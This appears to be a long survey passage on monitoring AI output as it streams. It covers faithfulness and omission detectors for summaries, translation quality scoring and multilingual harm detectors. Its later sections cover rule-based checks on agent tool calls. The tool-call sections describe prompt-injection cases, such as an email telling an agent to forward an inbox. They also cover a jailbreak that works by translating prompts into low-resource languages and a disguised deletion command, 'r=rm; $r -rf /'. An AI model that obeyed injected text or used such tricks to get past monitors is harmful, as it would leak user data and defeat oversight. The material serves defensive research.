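With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of faithful sentences in summaries of news articles rose from 81.5% to 87.0% on one dataset and from 87.9% to 90.8% on another. Harary and colleagues measured this with a larger version of MiniCheck, and ratings from GPT-4.1 also improved. Generation took about 1.4 times as long with the 8-billion-parameter model and up to 2.9 times as long with a 1-billion-parameter one. The method works only for those who can change the model's token scores, and they tested it only on English news.

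### Detectors that mark the unsupported words

A verdict on a sentence doesn't show the reader which word is wrong. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) gives every token in an answer a probability of being unsupported and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into a span. In the worked example, it should ideally highlight only "14%".

The larger version has 396 million parameters and processes 30 to 60 examples a second, or about 17 to 33 milliseconds each. Kovács and Recski trained and tested it on RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 model responses in which people had marked the unsupported parts. The model's F1 for deciding whether a response contains any error was 79.2 overall but only 59.7 on summaries. It missed 44% of the summaries that contained an error, and 36% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. When it also had to mark the unsupported words, its F1 on summaries fell to 44.6.

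LettuceDetect also scores lower on unfamiliar data. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random unsupported token a higher score than a random supported one. Guessing would score 50%. LettuceDetect scored 95.6% on question answering from RAGTruth, but 61.0% on the researchers' own dataset. A builder who wants to use it on medical notes, for example, would probably need to retrain it.

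### Probes that flag invented names and figures

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. They chose these details because each has a clear start and end in the text, whereas a claim often isn't clear until the end of a sentence. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled about 25,000 responses by searching the web. The training rewarded a probe for flagging at least one token in each invented detail, because only part of the detail may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

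On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe, which includes small changes to the model's weights, caught 72% of invented details with a false-positive rate of 10%. A plain probe that leaves the weights unchanged caught 65%. Either probe runs during generation and adds almost no delay.

However, these probes don't check whether a summary matches its source, because their labels depend on what is true in the world. If a summary of one company's report names a real competitor that the report never mentions, the probe isn't trained to flag it. It can also miss a false connection between two real names, and an invented figure such as "14%" can't be recognized without the report to compare it with.

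RAGognizer, the system from Ridder and colleagues, is a better fit because its training labels are based on comparing each answer with the documents the model received. It adds a small detector at a middle layer of the model and trains both together. The detector scored 90.3% AUROC on the RAGTruth questions and 77.0% on HDM-Bench, neither of which it had trained on. A probe from Obeso and colleagues scored 70.1% and 76.4%. The training also reduced the share of the model's responses with unsupported content, from 57% to 13% for Llama 2 7B and from 5.6% to 3.6% for the newer Qwen3-4B. All these tests used questions and answers, so accuracy on summaries could be lower, as it was for LettuceDetect.

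A customer who can't see inside a model can have an open model reread its output. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs the open model on the answer twice, once with the source and once without, and subtracts the internal states at each token. If a token comes from the source, removing the source should change its state a lot. The method scores the complete answer, and its last step smooths the scores using both earlier and later tokens. The subtraction uses only earlier text, so a builder could probably adapt it for streaming. Furumai and colleagues tested the method only on question answering.

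### A second model as judge

A general-purpose model can also check whether the source supports a new sentence. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) has GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash return a short reason and the exact unsupported words. An application can then find and mark those words in the summary.

In the figures Kovács and Recski give, GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.6% of the RAGTruth summaries with errors, but more than two-thirds of its flags were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), the newer GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 77.4% when it checked facts in summaries of conversations, which is about the same as Qwen3-32B's score on LLM-AggreFact.

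The figures in the table come from different tests, so they show only roughly how the approaches compare.

| Detector | How it works | Earliest verdict | Accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Scores the claim against the source | End of sentence | 70.4% balanced accuracy | About 70 ms per claim |
| MiniCheck | Same, with training on facts that need two sentences | End of sentence | 74.7% balanced accuracy | About 80 ms per claim |
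| MiniTruePrefixes | Checks whether a supported ending exists | Each token | F1 47.6 on natural errors | Generation takes 1.4 to 2.9 times as long when it guides the model |
| LettuceDetect | Marks unsupported tokens | End of sentence, if rerun | F1 59.7 on summaries | 17 to 33 ms per check |
| Probe for invented details | Reads the model's internal states | Each token | 72% recall at 10% false positives | Almost none |
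| GPT-4o as judge | Reads both texts and writes a verdict | End of sentence | 77.4% balanced accuracy | Not reported, but probably the longest |

A service that receives only text could run a small MiniCheck-style detector on every sentence and send the flagged sentences to a judge. As in any cascade, errors that the detector misses never reach the judge.

### Long sources

The source in the worked example has four sentences, but a real source may be a 10,000-token report, and the monitor may have to consult it for every sentence of the summary.

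Detectors such as LettuceDetect read in both directions, so they must reread the source for each check. With a 10,000-token source, checking a ten-sentence summary after every sentence means reading 100,000 source tokens. HallDetect reads the whole source five times per claim, once for each chunk size, so checking 20 claims would mean reading a million. A left-to-right detector like MiniTruePrefixes can process the source once, cache the result, and then process only the summary.

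Oukelmoun and colleagues point out that HallDetect runs its classifier at most 31 times per claim, however long the document is. But the chunks grow with the document. Articles in their main test set have 700 to 800 words, so the smallest chunk is about 50 words. In a 100,000-token document, the smallest chunk would be 6,250 tokens, and the classifier could easily miss a single sentence of evidence in it.

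The usual alternative is to search the source for a few relevant passages and check the claim against those. The monitor can index the source before the summary begins, so each search adds little delay. If the search misses the right passage, a correct claim looks unsupported and the monitor raises a false alarm. The monitor can also miss a false claim. For example, a report might give revenue growth of 4% for the second quarter and 1% for the third. A summary that gives 4% for the third quarter may pass if the search returns only the passage about the second.

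HallDetect reduces the first risk because it checks every chunk, but passages about other periods can cause false alarms. If the report also mentions that revenue fell last year, a chunk with that sentence may seem to contradict a correct claim about this year. One strong contradiction is enough to flag the whole response.

People also find it difficult to locate the evidence. The annotators for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) spent more time on this than on anything else, and the researchers built a tool to highlight likely passages for them.

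Some claims can be checked only against several passages together. In an example interview in *MiniCheck*, one speaker says that airlines consider both weather and labour problems beyond their control. Another speaker later accepts the excuse about weather but not the one about labour. A summary that says experts reject both excuses is wrong, but a detector can catch the error only if it reads the two remarks together. Checking "Revenue rose for the third quarter in a row" may require passages from three different sections, and splitting the sentence doesn't help because the claim is about all three quarters.

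If the search finds every passage a claim depends on, the monitor can join them and check the claim against all of them together. There is little evidence on how well this works. The MiniCheck paper acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't require evidence from widely separated passages, so its scores are weak evidence of how well checking works on long reports.

### Errors that only the end can settle

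A later sentence can change the meaning of an earlier one. Suppose a board approved a merger on the condition that a regulator agrees. The summary begins "The board approved the merger" and adds the condition two sentences later. A strict detector may flag the first sentence, although the complete summary is accurate. A monitor that only marks the sentence can remove the mark when the condition appears, but one that stops the response keeps the reader from seeing the condition at all.

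A checker can't confirm an omission until the summary ends, and omissions may be more common than unsupported statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated summaries of medical records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements. In another study, 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

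Every summary leaves things out, so the detector has to identify which facts matter. Lin and colleagues trained a model to do this, using doctor-written summaries from 5,000 hospital stays. The model estimates how likely a doctor would be to include the content of each sentence in the patient's notes. The system then takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and uses a language model to check whether the new summary covers each one.

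Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suggested omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician agreed with an average of 5.6 suggestions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to rank the sentences. About four in ten suggestions had neither clinician's support. Checking one summary took about 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents. That is fast enough for a hospital that prepares summaries before a doctor opens them, but too slow for someone waiting at a screen.

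The ranking depends only on the source, so the monitor can finish it before the model starts writing, then cross off each fact as the summary covers it. In the worked example, only the guidance would remain at the end, and the application could add a line about it within a fraction of a second.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for an omission by changing the source. To check whether the summary covers the guidance, their method would replace "unchanged" with "raised" in the report and measure how much less likely the same summary becomes:

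$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability that a language model gives the tokens of the summary $S$, $X$ is the original source and $X'$ is the altered one. If the summary mentions that the guidance is unchanged, the alteration should make the summary much less likely. If it omits the guidance, $\Delta$ should be close to zero.

On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without it, the method had an AUROC of 76–83%, depending on the language model. The best method that only compared the texts scored 64%. But rewording the fact also changed the probabilities, and when Karkehabadi and colleagues corrected for this in a simpler version of the method, its score fell to 59–62%. The method also needs someone to choose the fact in advance, whereas a monitor for omissions has to work out by itself which facts to check.

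## Checking translations as they are produced

A translation should include everything in its source, so a missing sentence is always an error. A monitor can detect the omission once the translation moves on to the next sentence, whereas it can't be sure that a summary has left something out until the summary ends.

Users rarely notice translation errors because they mostly ask for translations of text they can't read. If a German leaflet sets a limit of two tablets a day and the English version gives three, nothing in the English looks wrong.

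Such errors are common. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its latest translation models, includes an analysis of 5,000 translations by the previous version. About 56% had at least one problem with accuracy, and 21% left something out or added something. The new version reduced omissions and additions by 74%, which still leaves them in about one translation in 18. (Language models marked these errors, so the figures are approximate.)

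### Checks that need no language model

The table gives (invented) examples of the errors that matter most and a cheap check for each.

| Error | German source | Faulty translation | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed negation | Nicht mit Alkohol einnehmen. | Take with alcohol. | Look for a negative word in both texts |
| Wrong number | 1,5 ml täglich | 15 ml daily | Compare the numbers |
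| Wrong name | Frau Weber anrufen. | Call Ms Wagner. | Compare the names |
| Dropped sentence | Kühl lagern. Nicht einfrieren. | Keep cool. | Compare lengths |
| Invented text | Kühl lagern. | Keep cool and out of reach of children. | Compare lengths |
| Wrong language | Kühl lagern. | Conserver au frais. | Identify the language |

These checks take almost no time, but each needs some knowledge of the two languages. In German, "1,5" is one and a half and "1.500" is fifteen hundred. "Halb drei", literally "half three", means half past two, so a simple comparison of numbers would raise a false alarm on a correct translation. Names can change too, as when Köln becomes Cologne. "The doctor advises against it" can be a correct translation of a sentence with "nicht", although it has no negative word. A builder should therefore use most of these rules to trigger a more careful check, as in a cascade,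 rather than to block the text.

A monitor checking a streamed translation can flag a number that isn't in the source as suspicious as soon as it appears, but must wait until the sentence ends to tell whether a number has been left out.

Comparing the lengths of a source text and its translation works best for detecting missing text in short passages. Dropping one sentence out of ten shortens a translation by about 10%, which normal variation in length can easily hide. SEGALE-QE, a system from NVIDIA, splits both texts into sentences and matches each source sentence with its translation. It gives any unmatched sentence the worst possible score, as Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*.

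WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has a new task in which systems pick out translations with no errors. WMT (2026) suggests length ratios, language identification, and checks that formatting code is still intact as possible methods. The formatting check matters when software reads the translation. One broken tag can stop a video game from working, according to *Hy-MT3*.

### Scoring a translation without a reference

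Researchers have traditionally scored a translation by comparing it with one written by a person, called a reference. A live monitor has no reference, so it needs quality estimation, which uses only the source $s$ and the translation $t$:

$$\hat{y} = f(s, t)$$

COMET, a widely used family of scoring models, converts the source text and its translation into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then combines these into one score. Developers train these models on translations rated by people, usually by minimising the squared difference $(y - \hat{y})^2$ between the human score $y$ and the predicted score $\hat{y}$. On the scale that WMT used for most languages in 2025, 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect.

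Because a single number doesn't show which words are wrong, other systems mark error spans, the stretches of text that contain a mistake, and label each as minor or major. A common scheme deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a system that derives both the spans and the score from a single list of errors, and judges a translation error-free if the list is empty.

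*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's open Gemma 3 model to both jobs. MetricX-25 predicts a score, and GemSpanEval writes a list of errors. If a faulty word occurs twice in the translation, GemSpanEval also quotes the words around it so that the software can find the right one. Omissions are hard for any such system to mark because the missing words aren't in the translation. One entry at WMT25 solved this by inserting an empty tag where the missing text belonged.

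### How well the scores match human ratings

WMT tests whether a scorer ranks whole translation systems as human raters do, averaged over many passages, and whether it agrees with them about different translations of the same passage. The second test matters more for a monitor, which judges one passage at a time. The table shows scorers that work without a reference translation. The 2025 figures are accuracies from Lavie and colleagues, and the 2026 figures are correlations that *Hy-MT3* quotes from the official results, so the two years aren't comparable.

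| Scorer | How it works | Systems, 2025 | Passages, 2025 | Passages, 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COMETKiwi | Small trained model from 2022 | 52.6% | 48.4% | 0.43 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Trained model, 12 billion parameters | 68.1% | 52.4% | – |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted GPT-4.1 mini | 81.1% | 53.3% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted general model | 84.9% | 48.9% | – |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained model that reads only the translation | 57.2% | 49.4% | – |
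| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted general model | – | – | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted general model | – | – | 0.74 |

The organisers included Sentinel-cand as a warning. It scores translations without the source text, so it can't detect a reversed negation in a fluent sentence, yet it did slightly better than COMETKiwi and GPT-4.1 on passages. Much of the agreement with human ratings evidently comes from judging how well the translation reads. A builder who worries about dosages should test a scorer on sentences with planted dosage errors.

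The newer general models do much better than COMETKiwi in the 2026 results. But these tests compare several translations of one passage, while a monitor must decide whether a single translation is good enough. The error-free task is closer to what a monitor does. It counts a translation as error-free if people gave it at least 85 points and marked no errors.

Even that standard is unreliable, because people disagree about scores. When Tencent had ten annotators rate the same translations between Chinese and English, the standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged about 16 points out of 100. Many translations would pass a threshold of 85 with one annotator and fail with another.

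Marking the faulty words is harder still. GemSpanEval had the best F1 at WMT25, but it was only 13.5%, even though that version had access to a reference translation. It found 11% of the text that people had marked as wrong, and 28% of what it marked was wrong. A second group of human annotators had an F1 of 47.5%, but this fell to about 12% for translations from English into Chinese and Japanese. Software can use the marked spans to show a reviewer where to look, but they are too unreliable to be used for deleting words automatically.

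Learned scorers also do badly at detecting translations in the wrong language, dialect or script, which is often the easiest error to catch by rule. Some systems at WMT25 made this error, for instance by writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer could find translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. The figures are F1 scores, using the best possible threshold for each scorer.

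| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| Scorer that reads only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic figures look good only because so many of the translations were bad. Even a scorer that ignored the translation got 76%. For Serbian, a few lines of code that count Cyrillic letters would detect text in the wrong script without a model. Distinguishing Egyptian Arabic from standard written Arabic is much harder.

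A monitor should also use a different scorer from the one used to train the translator. A model trained to raise its COMET score learns to produce text that COMET scores too highly. When Lavie and colleagues excluded the translation systems most likely to have been trained this way, scores from most versions of COMET matched human judgments more closely.

### What the scores cost

COMET is about the size of LettuceDetect, the detector of unsupported words in summaries, so a check probably takes a few tens of milliseconds. General models cost more to run. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried to make them as cheap as possible by using GPT-5.4 with no reasoning step, asking only for a score without a list of errors, and sending up to 20 passages in one request. Scoring the WMT26 test set took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. A live monitor could group 20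 passages in a request only if many people were translating between the same two languages at once, since otherwise the first passage would have to wait for the other 19.

*Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of COMET that needs less computation. COMET processes text in 24 layers and normally gives a score after the last. The new version predicts a score after every layer and estimates how far that score is from the one the last layer would give. It stops as soon as this estimate falls below a chosen limit, so only difficult cases go through all 24 layers.

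With half the computation, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.309 to 0.292. Ordinary COMET had a correlation of 0.327, so the ability to stop early reduces accuracy somewhat even when the model runs every layer. A single user would hardly notice saving half of a 30-millisecond check. The method is more useful to a service that checks millions of sentences, or to one that scores several candidate translations and shows the best.

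Another version also predicts how far its score will be from a human's, with almost no extra computation. A cascade could use these predictions to escalate uncertain cases, although their correlation with the actual errors was only about 0.2.

Small language models are another option, especially for private conversations that shouldn't leave the user's device. *How Small Can You Go?* tests models with 350 million to 1.7 billion parameters on finding errors that change the meaning in English-to-German translations.

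### When translation starts before the sentence ends

In live interpretation, the source is unfinished too, because the system has to start translating while the speaker is still talking. The system's lag is how far it runs behind the speaker, measured in words or seconds.

*STACL* (2018) introduced a simple rule called wait-k. The system listens to $k$ words, then produces one word of translation for each further word it hears. When it produces its $t$-th word, the number of source words it has heard is

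$$g(t) = \min(k + t - 1,\; n)$$

where $n$ is the length of the source sentence. Once the speaker finishes, the system completes the translation with the whole sentence available.

Take the German sentence "Der Arzt empfiehlt die Einnahme dieses Mittels nicht", which means "The doctor does not recommend taking this medicine". The word for "not" comes last. With $k = 3$, a system that translates what it has heard so far would proceed like this:

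| Latest German word | English so far | What a monitor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| empfiehlt (recommends) | The | No error |
| die (the) | The doctor | No error |
| Einnahme (taking) | The doctor recommends | Correct unless "nicht" follows |
| dieses (of this) | The doctor recommends taking | Correct unless "nicht" follows |
| Mittels (medicine) | The doctor recommends taking this | Correct unless "nicht" follows |
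| nicht (not) | The doctor recommends taking this medicine | The meaning is reversed |

The monitor can stop the word "medicine", but the listener has already heard the five words before it. A more accurate detector wouldn't help, because the monitor has received only the same German words as the translator.

The two possible translations first differ at the third English word, which is "recommends" in one and "does" in the other. That word depends on the eighth German word, so the lag $k$ must satisfy $k + 3 - 1 \ge 8$, which means at least six words. At 150 words a minute, or 0.4 seconds a word, a six-word lag means 2.4 seconds of silence at the start, compared with 1.2 seconds for a three-word lag and 3.2 seconds if the system waits for the complete sentence.

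More generally, if the $t$-th word of the translation depends on the $p$-th word of the source, then $k$ must be at least $p - t + 1$. For a 20-word sentence with "nicht" at the end and the same English opening, $k$ would have to be at least 18 words, or about 7 seconds. No comfortable fixed lag is long enough for every sentence, so a system for medical appointments should probably wait for the end of each clause, at least when the clause contains advice.

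A model can also learn to guess words the speaker hasn't said yet. *STACL* trains its model to do this by using unfinished sentences. An ordinary translation model that follows the same rule does much worse when $k$ is small. But guessing works best for predictable words, and a speaker can add "nicht" to almost any recommendation, so a model that guesses the more common meaning will be wrong whenever the speaker intends the other.

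Sometimes different wording avoids the problem. "The doctor's advice on taking this medicine is" follows the German word order, so even a lag of one word leaves time to end the sentence with "to avoid it". But this wording makes the English clumsy, including in the many sentences that turn out to have no negation.

Errors are easier to correct in live captions than in speech, which an application can't withdraw. In the example, the software could replace "recommends" about 1.2 seconds after it appeared. If the translation were spoken, the software would have to add a spoken correction.

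IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition in quality estimation for speech, measures how closely scores agree with human judgments. It doesn't measure how many wrong words a listener hears before a warning, so a builder has to test that separately, using sentences whose meaning changes at the end.

### Detecting harm in other languages

A faithful translation can still be harmful, and chatbots answer in many languages without translating anything. The harm detectors described earlier therefore have to work outside English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, reports that PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119. It also says that the multilingual training data for such detectors relies heavily on machine translations of English examples.

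This may make them look better in tests than they are. *PolyGuard* (2025) built its test set partly from translated English examples. *SingGuard* (2026) compares results on this set and on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages. The F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in its loose setting, fell from 84.1 on PolyGuard's set to 52.0 on RTP-LX. The F1 of WildGuard, a detector that shares its name with the safety dataset, fell from 76.9 to 55.2. SingGuard's own 8-billion-parameter detector scored 89.4 on RTP-LX. The two sets also differ in content, so translation doesn't explain the whole drop.

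Outside English, detectors seem to fail mainly by missing harmful text. Several in that comparison kept their precision high by flagging too little. *MrGuard* (2025) also found that the detectors WildGuard and Aegis-2.0 did well in English but much worse in other languages. MrGuard's own detector lost little accuracy, but it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which would delay live checks. All of these figures are entirely or mainly for prompts. Responses may be harder to check because the detector also has to recognise technical terms in the answer.

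Models' own safety training can be weak in the same languages. The 2026 review cites a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful English prompts into languages with little training data raised the attack success rate on one model from under 1% to 79%. Newer models may do better, but *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also cites attacks that mix several languages in one prompt.

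A builder can check the output in its original language or translate it into English and use an English detector. Checking it directly is faster and keeps slang and insults that a translation might soften. Translating first allows the use of the best-tested detectors but adds delay. In the earlier example, the monitor had 0.83 seconds for each 50-token chunk. A translator that also writes 60 tokens a second would use all of that time before the 0.15-second check began, and the monitor would fall further behind with every chunk. The translator would also have to wait for complete sentences to avoid the "nicht" problem.

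A faster translator can be less accurate in the languages where it is needed most. On Tencent's own scale of 0 to 100, its smallest model scored 88 for translation between English and a set of mostly well-supported languages, but 77 for 64 languages with less training data. Its largest model scored 95 and 93 for the same two groups. The largest model may still be fast enough, because it activates only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

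It makes sense for most services to check every chunk in its original language, then add a second check on a translation for languages in which the first detector misses too much. Both checks need testing on text that native speakers wrote.

A translation service needs a different rule for harmful content, because someone who receives a threatening letter in a foreign language has good reason to want an accurate translation. A monitor that blocks every threat would keep that person from learning about the danger. The monitor can instead run a harm detector on both the source and the translation, and treat a threat that appears only in the translation as an error.

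## Checking tool calls with fixed rules

Detectors for free text can only estimate how likely it is that something is wrong. A tool call is more regular. It names a function and labels each argument, so ordinary code can check much of it and will give the same verdict every time. Suppose a finance agent at a company called Acme writes this call:

```
send_email(
  to = "cfo@acme.example",
  subject = "Third quarter",
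  attachments = ["q3_results.xlsx"]
)
```

A tool call arrives in fragments. A monitor may be able to reject a banned tool from its name alone, but an incomplete argument can be misleading. A payment amount that starts with "10" may turn out to be 10 dollars or 10,000. The address "cfo@acme.example" may be the start of "cfo@acme.example.mailbox.test", which belongs to someone else. Most checks therefore have to wait for the complete call. They then delay the action by their full running time, whereas checks on text can run while the user reads earlier sentences.

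### Five questions, cheapest first

A monitor can stop at the first failed check, so it makes sense to start with those that need the least information.

1. **Is the call well formed?** Most models write calls in JSON, a standard format for structured data. A schema lists the arguments a tool accepts, their types and which of them it requires. An email without a recipient fails here.
2. **May the agent use this tool?** An agent that reports results has no need to delete files.
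3. **Are the arguments within limits?** The limit might be 20 recipients or a payment of $500.
4. **Does the user's permission cover the target?** The agent's own account may open the payroll file, but the junior analyst who asked for it may not.
5. **Does sensitive data flow somewhere it shouldn't?** An email to a customer may be fine until it contains unpublished results.

The first three checks need only the call and a list of rules. The fourth needs a lookup in the company's permission system, and the fifth needs a record of where the agent got its data.

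### One rule and three calls

Acme wants the agent to email quarterly results only to people inside the company. In plain pseudocode, the rule could be:

```
trigger:    the agent is about to call send_email
condition:  an attachment has the label "quarterly results"
            and any address in to, cc or bcc
            does not end in "@acme.example"
response:   block the call and tell the agent why
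```

The table shows what happens to three calls.

| Call | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Results attached, to cfo@acme.example | False, because the only address is inside the company | The email goes out |
| Same email, with a copy to analyst@bank.example | True | The monitor blocks it |
| No attachment, to analyst@bank.example: "Revenue was $364 million" | False, because there is no labelled attachment | The email goes out |

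The third email leaks the results, but the rule checks only attachments and misses it. Blocking every message that contains the word "revenue" would catch this email but would also block many harmless ones.

If the condition only checked whether "@acme.example" appeared somewhere in the address, the mailbox.test address above would pass. JSON Schema, a common language for such checks, matches patterns this way unless the rule's author marks where the pattern must begin and end.

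### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing rules that pair a condition with a response. Their software pauses the agent to check the rules before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. If a rule's condition is true, the software can stop the agent, ask the user, run a different action or have the model reconsider.

Researchers tested hand-written rules on a coding agent with 25 types of risky request, 30 of each. The agent tried to run code for 422 of the 750 requests, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. For two types of request, the agent's code did not contain the flaw, and excluding those, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. They had written the rules for the same 25 types of risk, so the test shows how well rules stop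 problems that their writers expect.

AgentSpec also prevented every hazardous action in tests on a household robot agent. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things that are allowed to get wet, covered 96 hazardous tasks. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Writing rules takes work, so the researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write them from examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one for the robot that banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. A person should probably review such rules before they are used.

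AgentSpec acts only when a rule's trigger occurs. If Acme's agent uploaded the results to a public folder instead of emailing them, the rule above would not run.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every call that no rule allows, so it would stop the upload even if nobody had anticipated it. The system follows least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool with certain arguments, and Progent applies the forbidding rules first. When it blocks a call, it normally sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

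The right permissions depend on the task, so a language model writes a policy for each request and updates it as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do whatever is in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more tools. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

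Both the real task and the attack would widen the policy. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If it finds one, the change needs approval. For example, a change that limits Slack messages to one recipient goes through automatically, but one that adds permission to send email needs approval.

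Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks that include prompt injections. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second test set, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

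These tests simulated a careless user by approving every change automatically, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The protection came from the policies GPT-4o wrote. The first policy alone, written before the agent had read any outside data, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which makes such reviews practical.

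Progent prevents fewer attacks when the agent's model already resists prompt injection well. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious text in a tool result could cause an update that relaxes those policies. With the solver, such an update requires the user's approval. But in the Alice example, the legitimate request and the malicious one both come from an email, and the solver can't identify for the user which one is malicious.

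### CaMeL

Acme could forbid all email to outsiders, which would block the third call but also every email to a customer. To block only the emails that reveal results, the monitor needs a record that the $364 million figure came from the results file.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, tracks this. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the earlier system works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for the task as a short program. A second model extracts information from files, emails and web pages but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and attaches a record to each value, listing its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and these records, then allows or denies the call.

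Suppose a user asks the agent to tell the bank's analyst how the quarter went. The plan reads the results file, extracts the revenue and sends an email. A record attached to the revenue figure allows only Acme staff to read it, and the analyst isn't on the staff, so the policy denies the call. The policy would still deny it if the email were reworded, because the record stays with the figure. This works only if the results file had the right restriction to begin with.

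The records also help against an attack that doesn't change the plan. If the plan is to email an invoice to the address on a supplier's web page, an attacker can change the address on the page. The agent would still call the right tools in the right order. A policy could require invoice addresses to come from the user or the company's directory.

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL limits an agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all the AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Shi and colleagues say it makes the agent less useful and requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent sits between the agent and its tools. The loss of usefulness probably depends on the task. For example, the planning model never sees the contents of Alice's email, so it can't plan the steps the email asks for.

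### Shell commands

Rules are easiest to write when each tool does one thing. A coding agent often has a shell tool, which takes a single piece of text and runs it as commands, so it can do almost anything. A rule that blocks the deletion command `rm -rf /` would miss `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which does the same thing.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes software that first rewrites a command in several ways to expose such tricks. The software then checks every version against 170 rules and uses the most severe verdict. It also keeps a history of the session, because reading a password file, encoding it and uploading the result may each seem harmless alone. Seven patterns cover known sequences of this kind.

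AgentTrust gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang had assembled. It was also right on about 93% of disguised commands from a second collection, but Yang had patched the rules by then and doesn't present this as a test on unseen cases. The results reported here for AgentSpec and Progent also come from their developers' own tests. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues advise more caution about research on runtime enforcement than about better-reviewed areas, because much of it has not been peer reviewed.

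### Checks that catch ordinary mistakes

Tool calls are also worth checking because agents make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering customers. About two-thirds of these had no added complication, yet even the best agent failed a quarter of the time. The most common mistake for stronger models was leaving out a necessary call, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event.

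The researchers added three guardrails that run before each call. One checks the arguments, another checks for skipped steps, and the third checks for irrelevant or repeated calls. If any guardrail finds a problem, the agent receives feedback and can retry up to twice. If the second retry also fails, the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

Scores rose by 2.8 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and made 2 of the 429 previously successful tasks fail. This raised the success rate from 74% to 79%, although some of the 30 might have succeeded on a second attempt without the guardrails.

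The three guardrails that Naik and colleagues call rule-based all run on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model generated the tasks and judged the results, so its blind spots could affect the tasks, the guardrails and the judging. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms in the test.

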